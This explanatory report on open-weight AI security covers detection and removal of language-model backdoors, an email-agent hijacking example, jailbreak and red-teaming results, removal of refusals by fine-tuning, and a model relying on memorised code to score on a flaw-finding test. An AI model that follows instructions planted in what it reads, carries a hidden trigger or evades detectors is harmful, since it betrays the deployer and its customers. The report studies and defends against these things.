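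These are not language models, and later researchers have extended the result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers networks that the developer has also scrambled to hide their workings. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves a version for deep networks whose first layer compresses the input using random weights. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could not detect these backdoors. The proof doesn't cover ordinary language models, because training normally shapes their first layer.

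All these proofs also assume an attacker who constructs the weights, as Khilar notes, and this condition matters more for a bank choosing a model. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less control, because the model must learn to recognise the trigger from examples. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that poisoning cannot install a rule for recognising the trigger if the rule is too hard to learn, and that someone with the weights can work out any rule that training can install. If Kaneko is right, open weights give a deployer a real chance against poisoned web pages or data, but perhaps none against a skilled and dishonest developer.

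### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether they carry germs. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to do this.

One of their examples is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers, with results that wrap around at some limit, as on a clock. It is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. Someone who needs $x + y$ can avoid asking for it directly by picking a random number $u$ and computing

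$$P\big(P(x + u) + P(y - u)\big)$$

The $u$ cancels, so the answer is right if all three calls are right. That happens about 61 per cent of the time, since $0.85^3 \approx 0.61$. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Even if $P$ always gets the original sum wrong, the method still works, because it spreads the question over random inputs, and $P$ gets most of those right.

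Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods remove backdoors from models for several kinds of task. Their only assumptions about the model are ones the bank can check for itself. But the correct answers must follow certain patterns, such as one close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. House prices might follow such a pattern. No known pattern of this kind connects a customer's question to the right reply, so the proofs don't yet help the bank clean its chatbot.

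The methods need only the model's answers, so a customer of a closed model could use them too.

### What the detectors of 2026 can find

Language models do reveal some backdoors. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. It prompts a model with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. It then tries each recurring string as a trigger.

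A real trigger tends to have three measurable effects: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes much more predictable, and the model stops giving its usual answers. The scanner ranks the strings by these effects and checks whether the highest-ranked ones change what the model writes. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough.

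The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them produce a fixed sentence, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were one per cent, a scan of the more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in mid-2025 would have wrongly flagged about 2,000. That would be a serious problem for the platform but a small one for the bank, which could pick another model.

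Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed triggers, and their method may do worse with others. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's first step on a model with a backdoor for prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the topic, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test used one setting, whereas Microsoft's scanner tries hundreds, so the full scanner might have found more.

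Hughes and colleagues built a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. The defender had the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. The most successful method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments and ranked them by how often each produced the misbehaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings.

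That figure overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and tried every candidate in the right position. A bank could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but if the trigger were two tokens long, a vocabulary of 50,000 would give 2.5 billion possible pairs. Three methods that search for triggers without such a list never found the real one. They instead found general jailbreaks, which are inputs that would make many models misbehave.

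Jailbreaks also make the ranking less reliable. In one model, 97 per cent of random candidates got past the safety filter, so a top rank for the trigger was meaningless. Hughes and colleagues could separate most real triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how each input affected the link between the weights and the behaviour. This requires access to the weights. They also suggest that a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion, even if nobody finds a trigger.

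Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token $v$ in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares each token's score $s_v$ with its average $\mu_v$ and spread $\sigma_v$ over a few clean fine-tuned models:

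$$z_v = \frac{s_v - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

The token with the highest $z_v$ is suspected to be part of the trigger. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, that token was "ledger", out of 49,152 candidates. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

Khilar then set out to beat the method and succeeded. An attacker who knows how it works can penalise high scores during training, which makes the method fail while the backdoor still works every time. Attackers who prepare could also cause trouble for some other defences, and publishing a detector lets them prepare. Anderson's symmetry between attackers and defenders applies here in its original form, because both sides can study the same detector.

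Finding a trigger is also different from removing the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar result in models that switched from English to French or German on a trigger. Some internal features showed almost perfectly whether the trigger was present, but those features didn't necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features did suppress it. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, but a bank would not know them.

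Deployers can also run a crude test without using the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed each model's output back to it as the next prompt to see whether the hidden behaviour would appear. This exposed five of six backdoored models but missed one architecture entirely.

No published method finds every backdoor, and the best results come from tests on backdoors that researchers planted in fairly small models. For the bank, a scan is worth running because it may catch a careless attacker, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

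### What a signature proves

Since inspection is unreliable, it makes sense to ask where a model came from. A developer can sign a model's files with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the files come from whoever holds that key and that nobody has changed them since.

This protects the bank from a stranger who swaps the files on a hosting site or uploads a doctored copy under a famous name. It also makes comparisons like Khilar's more useful, because the bank can be sure it is comparing against the original that the developer published.

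But a signature doesn't show what the files do. As the *Primer* points out, a signed file can contain a model with a deliberate backdoor. Jia Tan put genuine signatures on the bad versions of xz. Signing also doesn't help if an honest developer unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages. The developer's signature doesn't cover a copy that someone else has fine-tuned. Whoever made that copy can sign it, and the bank then has to decide whether to trust them.

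### Agents hijacked by what they read

A sound model in clean files can still cause harm once the bank deploys it. Suppose the bank has an AI agent that reads incoming email and can look up accounts. An attacker emails an invoice containing a line that instructs the agent to forward the latest customer records to an outside address. The agent receives both the bank's instructions and the attacker's email as text, and it may follow the attacker's instructions as well as the bank's.

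*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this agent hijacking. The attacker puts malicious instructions in data that the agent may read, such as emails, websites or code. The attacker doesn't need access to the bank's machines or a copy of the model.

In the competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against each model. The number of successes varied sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always harder to hijack. A bank can therefore gain a lot by comparing models before it chooses one.

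CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides such a comparison. CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office and hid instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and chose the best one for each model and situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

A perfect score against known attacks is only partly reassuring, because real attackers can invent new ones. CAISI had seen this with an earlier version of Claude, which resisted known attacks well but was much more vulnerable to new ones that testers designed for it. CAISI therefore also tested GLM-5.2 with an automated system that repeatedly invented and improved attacks on a single task. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

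In that comparison, CAISI tested the closed models with the extra safeguards their developers run around them, but tested GLM-5.2 with none, as a deployer would first receive it. Some of the gap may therefore come from the safeguards rather than the models. If so, the bank could close part of it by adding its own filters.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't depend on Z.ai for access. An outside attacker can do the same. Like the fraudster with the chatbot, the attacker can then practise in private and send the bank only the invoice that works.

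The bank can run the same search first, but the attacker needs only one success. However, the attacker doesn't know the bank's exact instructions, filters and account permissions, so an invoice that works on the attacker's own copy of the model may fail at the bank. Which side gains more probably depends on how much of that surrounding system the bank builds and keeps private.

Keeping a model closed doesn't remove the problem, because attacks can transfer between models, as the ones made with Vicuna and Llama 2 did. In the competition, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, though not the other way round.

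Banks that use open weights also have to do more of the defending themselves. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested how well eight open-weight models resisted people who tried to talk them out of their restrictions. A single message worked about 13 per cent of the time on average, but an attack spread over a longer conversation worked 64 per cent of the time. They think some developers leave protection to whoever deploys the model. (They work for Cisco, which sells such protection.)

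As with its chatbot, the bank can tighten its filters or switch to a more robust model. Once the bank stops using a copy of a model, that copy is no longer a danger to it. The bank can also fine-tune the model to ignore the attacks it has found, but this requires the weights or the provider's help.

Other repairs leave the model unchanged. The bank can stop the agent from sending email outside the company, or require an employee to approve any transfer of customer records. An attacker might still hijack the agent, but the agent could no longer send the records out on its own.

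## Whether safeguards can survive a hostile owner

Nobody can repair the criminal's private copy the way the bank can repair its own agent, so the copy's only safeguards are the ones the developer built into the weights before publishing them. If the criminal couldn't remove those safeguards, the developer could protect everyone in advance, including people who have never downloaded a model, and much of the argument against open weights would no longer hold.

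A developer can try to keep a hostile owner from misusing a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by making sure it never learns the dangerous skill. Teaching the model a missing skill can take the owner much more work than removing a refusal, which only requires changing what the model is willing to do.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusals tend to be easy to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation from a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. A little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden capability back. Refusal training is mostly fine-tuning of this kind, so a model that declines to explain something generally still contains the information.

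In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make safeguards last longer, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their idea was to rehearse the attack during training. The training program makes a temporary copy of the model and lets a simulated attacker fine-tune it for harm. It measures how well the attack worked, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. It repeats this with many attacks while also checking that the model stays good at ordinary tasks. In simplified form, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

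$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$$

Here $a$ is a simulated attack drawn from a set $A$, and $a(\theta)$ is the weights after that attack. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is large if the attacked model is good at harmful tasks, $L_{\text{useful}}$ is large if the original model is bad at ordinary ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals.

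The weak point is the set $A$ of attacks that the developer thought to simulate. Training makes the model resist these attacks, and the developer hopes it will resist others too. But a real attacker chooses a method after the developer has finished, and can keep trying new ones on a private machine.

Later that year, Qi and colleagues retested this defence and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the test could make a seemingly durable safeguard fail. Sometimes a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements in a training run, was enough. They warned that durability tests can easily mislead people, and advised researchers to limit their claims to threat models they had examined thoroughly. They did not conclude that durable safeguards are impossible.

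Earlier researchers had also found that the method made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiments for that reason, and because it was expensive and delicate to run. A developer who publishes a model wants people to use it, and may not accept these side effects for a safeguard that might fail anyway.

Researchers have since proposed dozens of other defences. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reported that attackers could consistently undo existing defences within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights, based on a handful of examples.) A defence that lasts 300 steps instead of 30 does better in laboratory tests but hardly hinders a criminal because, as they point out, someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run more.

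It is also hard to tell which defences work well. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" because each group of researchers chooses its own attacks, threat model and measurements. It introduces a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering. Three months later, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached the conclusion stated in its title.

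A developer deciding today whether to publish a dangerous model can't count on its refusals. A better method of tamper resistance may turn up, and Özcan and colleagues could still be right that it is too early to give up on it.

### Never teaching the skill

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, took the other approach and removed a subject from the training data, in this case biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They tested the models with a public set of exam questions on related but fairly harmless material, as a stand-in for knowledge of real weapons.

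The filter worked in two stages. A program first checked every document against a list of suspicious terms. More than 90 per cent contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, then examined the rest and discarded those that were really about the unwanted subject. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of the total.

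The exam had four options per question, so random guessing should score 25 per cent, but always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no clear loss of general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

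The researchers then attacked the models as a hostile owner could, training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject filtered out of their training data. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, and lasted more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after the main training.

One of those methods was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. But fine-tuning quickly undid it, even when the training data was harmless encyclopedia text. An honest business adapting such a model could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. The same harmless training did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

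These are the best results for any safeguard against a hostile owner, but O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They are more hopeful that attackers will struggle to get the text to train on. The dataset they used, together with its exam questions, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons knowledge should be harder to collect than a harmless substitute. They admit nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

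The test also favoured the filter because the researchers drew up their list of suspicious terms from the same 24,453 documents that they later used for the attack. In practice, a developer has to guess what knowledge a future attacker will want from the model, and could miss a topic.

### When the owner supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use information it is given in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models answered well despite lacking the facts themselves.

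Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely fixed this, because the model then had trouble using the passage. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an owner who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This gap is serious because a misuser who holds the weights can do both.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right document with a search tool could simply read it, so the model adds little. That seems right if the model only repeats the answer. It is less convincing if the misuser can find the papers but not understand them, since language models are good at explaining difficult papers. The models in their study were too small to show how much such explanations would help.

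Filtering may also do nothing against some harms. Other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, and some of their models became easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A developer can remove a precise scientific fact because it appears in only a small fraction of the training documents. But rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can learn it from almost any text.

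If that is right, filtering can do little about the fraudster who wants persuasive emails to send to the bank's staff, because writing a convincing message is an ordinary skill that every customer wants. Filtering suits rare, specialised knowledge that few legitimate users would miss, so it may be more useful against biological weapons than against fraud.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. The approach failed, and the training often raised the models' exam scores, perhaps because the false documents made them more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

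### Filtering hacking out of a model that writes code

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied the same idea to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because it did not want the model to extend what people can do with freely available AI.

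Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The biology models, by comparison, did no better than chance on the harder exam.

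Part of the reason may be that hacking overlaps so much with programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model that can follow a large program and reason about why it crashes already has most of the skills needed to exploit the crash. Attacking software is also a bit like answering the biology questions with the passage supplied, because the attacker can give the model the target's code. Removing enough material to prevent this would probably ruin the model's ability to program.

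The cut looks more useful when compared with the last row of the table. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have done better than DeepSeek's model on this test without the cut, but now an attacker who wants the strongest open model for the job gains nothing by switching to Kimi. Moonshot therefore got roughly what it said it wanted, though only relative to what DeepSeek had already published.

Constantin reports the score of the model as released, not its score after someone has tried to teach it the missing material. An attacker might recover the lost ten points with some fine-tuning. Text for such training is scarce in biology, but in cybersecurity anyone can download a program like Metasploit, which includes working attacks on known flaws.

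The filter also hurts defenders, since a model that fails twice as often at exploiting flaws is less useful to the bank's penetration testers. The loss may be smaller for staff who only want to find and repair flaws. Moonshot's figures don't show whether it is, because they include no coding score for the version trained without the cuts. A determined attacker also has more reason than a hospital's IT technician to restore the missing skill, so this kind of filter could weaken the technician more than the attacker.

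A developer could reduce the harm to defenders by restoring the skill for people it trusts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a closed model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge when a trusted user logs in. Moonshot could similarly offer the unfiltered Kimi to vetted security teams on its own servers. Those teams would then depend on Moonshot for access, which many of them wanted to avoid by using open weights.

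### Testing a model as its worst owner would use it

A developer who can't rely on safeguards can instead test how dangerous the model is without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, as Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed that a capable, hostile owner would get the model, and fine-tuned it to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they also let it search the web, to cover cases where the owner supplies knowledge the model lacks.

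The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse in biology and cybersecurity than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. It may have done slightly better in biology than the open-weight models already available, but not by enough to advance the frontier substantially. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

A test like this is more informative than counting refusals. Few criminals have OpenAI's computing power or its experience in training models, so if the company's own staff can't make a model dangerous, most misusers probably can't either. The result also doesn't depend on any safeguard lasting, so it avoids the problem Qi and colleagues identified.

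OpenAI's tests don't completely solve the problem of a hostile owner, because the testers may have missed a better attack. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, since the attacks they tried can give only a lower bound on the worst case. Methods for improving a finished model also get better with time, and people will be able to apply them to weights that are already published. OpenAI tested only two kinds of harm, so its results give no assurance about others, such as fraud or harassment.

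Half of OpenAI's argument was a comparison with models that others had already released. Shevlane and Dafoe would have developers leave that comparison out. The comparison with o3 is stronger because it refers to a fixed level of risk, but its value depends on how well OpenAI judged where to put the threshold.

A developer can use the test to decide whether to publish a model, but the test doesn't make the model safer. If the fine-tuned version is dangerous, the developer has to retrain the model on filtered data, limit access, or keep the weights private. GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks on its own, might well fail a version of this test that used a fixed threshold.

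### How the safeguards of released models have held up

Some of the leading open-weight models of 2026 assisted with potentially harmful tasks even with their safeguards intact. The safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. CAISI, in the United States, also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. When CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, the model assisted with exploit development and offensive operations "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

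Z.ai put more effort into safeguarding GLM-5.3. It told Reuters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, Baptista and Chen reported. But of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are part of the weights.

In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's safeguards could survive three techniques, trying each 50 times in a simulated setting. According to *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk's (2026) blog post about their report, the model complied 64 per cent of the time when they misled it about the situation, 92 per cent when they used a form of control that Anthropic doesn't offer to Claude's customers, and 100 per cent after they altered the weights.

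Altering the weights took about 2,200 hours of chip time, which cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused 2 to 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90 per cent, and did no worse than the original on science questions.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. It reported that the same attacks failed against its own safeguarded models. Vonk points out that two of the three attacks couldn't be tried on Claude through its API, because one requires the weights, which Anthropic keeps, and the other requires a kind of control that Anthropic doesn't allow. Only the misleading story tested both models' refusals, and Claude did better on it. The other two results show the advantage of keeping a model closed, regardless of how well it was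 trained.

There is still little reason to doubt the main finding. The CAISI and SaferAI results for GLM-5.2 support it, and neither organisation sells models. Modified versions of GLM-5.3, made by people with no stake in Anthropic's business, also appeared online within days of its release.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that the research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the companies can patch those models for every user at once. Developers have also begun to publish separate safeguards for open models. Mistral's Shieldstral is a small classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. It could help the bank with its chatbot, but the criminal would not turn it on.

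Casper and colleagues think part of the problem is that there has been little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models. More research might well improve the defences the bank uses, but it is less clear that it would produce a refusal that costs a hostile owner much more than $1,200 to remove.

### Modified copies and what a platform can do about them

Most misusers don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because somebody else has already done it. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That figure is based on labels, so it includes small and outdated models as well as capable ones, and it doesn't show how many people used any of them for harm.

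Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of that. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had explicitly advertised for offensive hacking. In November, the same person still offered another version without safeguards on the site to users who accepted certain conditions. The maker says this model refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, which is within the range that Anthropic measured on its own altered copy. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it removed one model and left others.

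Judging models by how their makers advertise them is easy to administer, but it mostly affects the advertising, since a maker can delete the word "offensive" from a page without changing the model. A rule against every model without safeguards would be clearer, but makers might respond by no longer labelling their uploads, which would make the models harder for Hugging Face to find. Casual users would also have more trouble finding them, which would be some benefit.

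Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering stripped models to everyone. The cost figures support that distinction. Needing a few thousand dollars and the necessary skill won't stop an organised gang, but it would stop a teenager who wants to harass a classmate, or a petty fraudster who has never trained a model. Taking down modified copies therefore protects people mainly from misusers who can't or won't modify a model themselves, and only as long as the copies are hard to find elsewhere.

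Hardware is another obstacle to misusing the largest models. Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 comes in 141 files and needs data-centre equipment, so a misuser without that equipment would have to rent it. The rental companies might notice some abuse, but they can see much less of what a customer does with a privately run model than a closed model's provider can see of what its users do.

The people who make modified copies say most of their users mean no harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, says the process turns a model into "an answering machine". He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the debate. He has an interest in believing this, and nobody has published a count of who downloads these models or why.

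Woodward agrees that unrestricted models are effective tools for security professionals who investigate flaws. But defenders may not always need a modified copy. Hugging Face investigated its July break-in with GLM-5.2, and the original model was probably permissive enough, since it refused so little in SaferAI's and CAISI's tests. Defenders will probably need modified copies more often if developers succeed in making open models refuse more, because a stricter GLM would refuse investigators as well as criminals, as the closed models did.

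Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. Stokel-Walker reports that Arditi would like researchers to look for something between a model that only its developer controls and one with almost no restrictions. A security team could then have a model that writes attack code for testing but still refuses to help with, say, biological weapons. That would suit honest deployers, but a misuser could still remove the remaining refusals and get that help, unless the developer had kept the knowledge out of the model.

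A takedown on one site also leaves any copies on other sites in place. In November 2026 the security company Malspark found five collections of harmful model files on Hugging Face, several labelled as uncensored. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three were meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where the page showed 173 downloads.

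After a platform removes a trojan, a public warning can eliminate copies that were already downloaded, because people who hear that they have one will delete it. People who downloaded a model without refusals wanted it that way, so a notice that Hugging Face has withdrawn it would only give them a reason to keep a backup.

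## Who gains when attackers and targets have the same model

A criminal can remove the refusals from a downloaded model, so a bank's safety may depend on how its own staff use the same model or a better one. Saxe and Zuckerberg expect defenders to gain more, because defenders are more numerous, have more chips and control the systems under attack. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, is also optimistic. According to The Next Web, he thinks the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

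The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. Researchers can set models to attack simulated networks and count how often the models get in, and public databases record the flaws that people find in real software. This evidence doesn't apply to harms such as fraud, where the target often has nothing to patch.

### How far open models trail closed ones

For now, the most capable models are closed, and open models of similar capability are released some months later. Defenders with early access to the closed models can use those months to prepare.

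AISI measured the delay in July 2026 with two tests. The first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight would typically need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

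On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, was five months behind on the short tasks. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

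AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the test measures what a model can do against a weakly defended target. CAISI reached a similar result in the same month and rated GLM-5.2's hacking skills level with Opus 4.6's.

The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker, or a defender looking for vulnerabilities, could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model, though each would be weaker.

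In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported an October estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and combines many cybersecurity tests into one scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

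The October figure doesn't mean the lag had grown since July. Epoch seems to count back from October, and a lag measured to the current date grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model. AISI counts back from the day the open model came out. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, four to six months after the two OpenAI models on either side of it, which is within AISI's range.

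AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached this level even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from its training.

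Some open models are much further behind. CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on 41 tasks in which the best possible result was an attack that could run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most cyber-capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks. But an attacker can choose the best open model available, so how far that model lags matters most.

Hardware may not hold attackers back for long either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' general performance within a year. If the same holds for hacking skills, the petty criminal and the hospital's only technician will both be able to run a model with today's best skills on an ordinary computer fairly soon.

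### What defenders can do with a few months

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders Mythos Preview in April 2026, but another closed model caught up quickly. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. It said the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

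With so few runs, the two models may be equally good. But GPT-5.5 didn't end the head start as an open model would, because OpenAI can watch its customers and close their accounts. Attackers couldn't get a private copy of a similar model until Z.ai published GLM-5.3. In tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the company's two-week delay in publishing the weights with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent registration requirement for organisations using their most capable hacking models.

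A head start prevents an attack only if somebody finds the flaw, the maintainers repair it and the owners install the repair, all before attackers get a similar model. The repair for the critical Apache flaw came out 16 days after the first report. If one of Z.ai's partners had found a flaw like that on the first day of the delay, and the repair had taken as long, the weights would have been public before the repair was ready.

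Outside testers have since confirmed that GLM-5.3 can carry out parts of a realistic attack. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, tested it on 13 attacks on simulated networks, based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, for example by breaking into one application and using it to reach other machines. No open-weight model had done better in Irregular's tests.

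The same company found a reason to be careful with scores for finding flaws. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original program can spot where somebody has changed it. That wouldn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original, which is the kind both the bank and the criminal are looking for. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on memory in this way.

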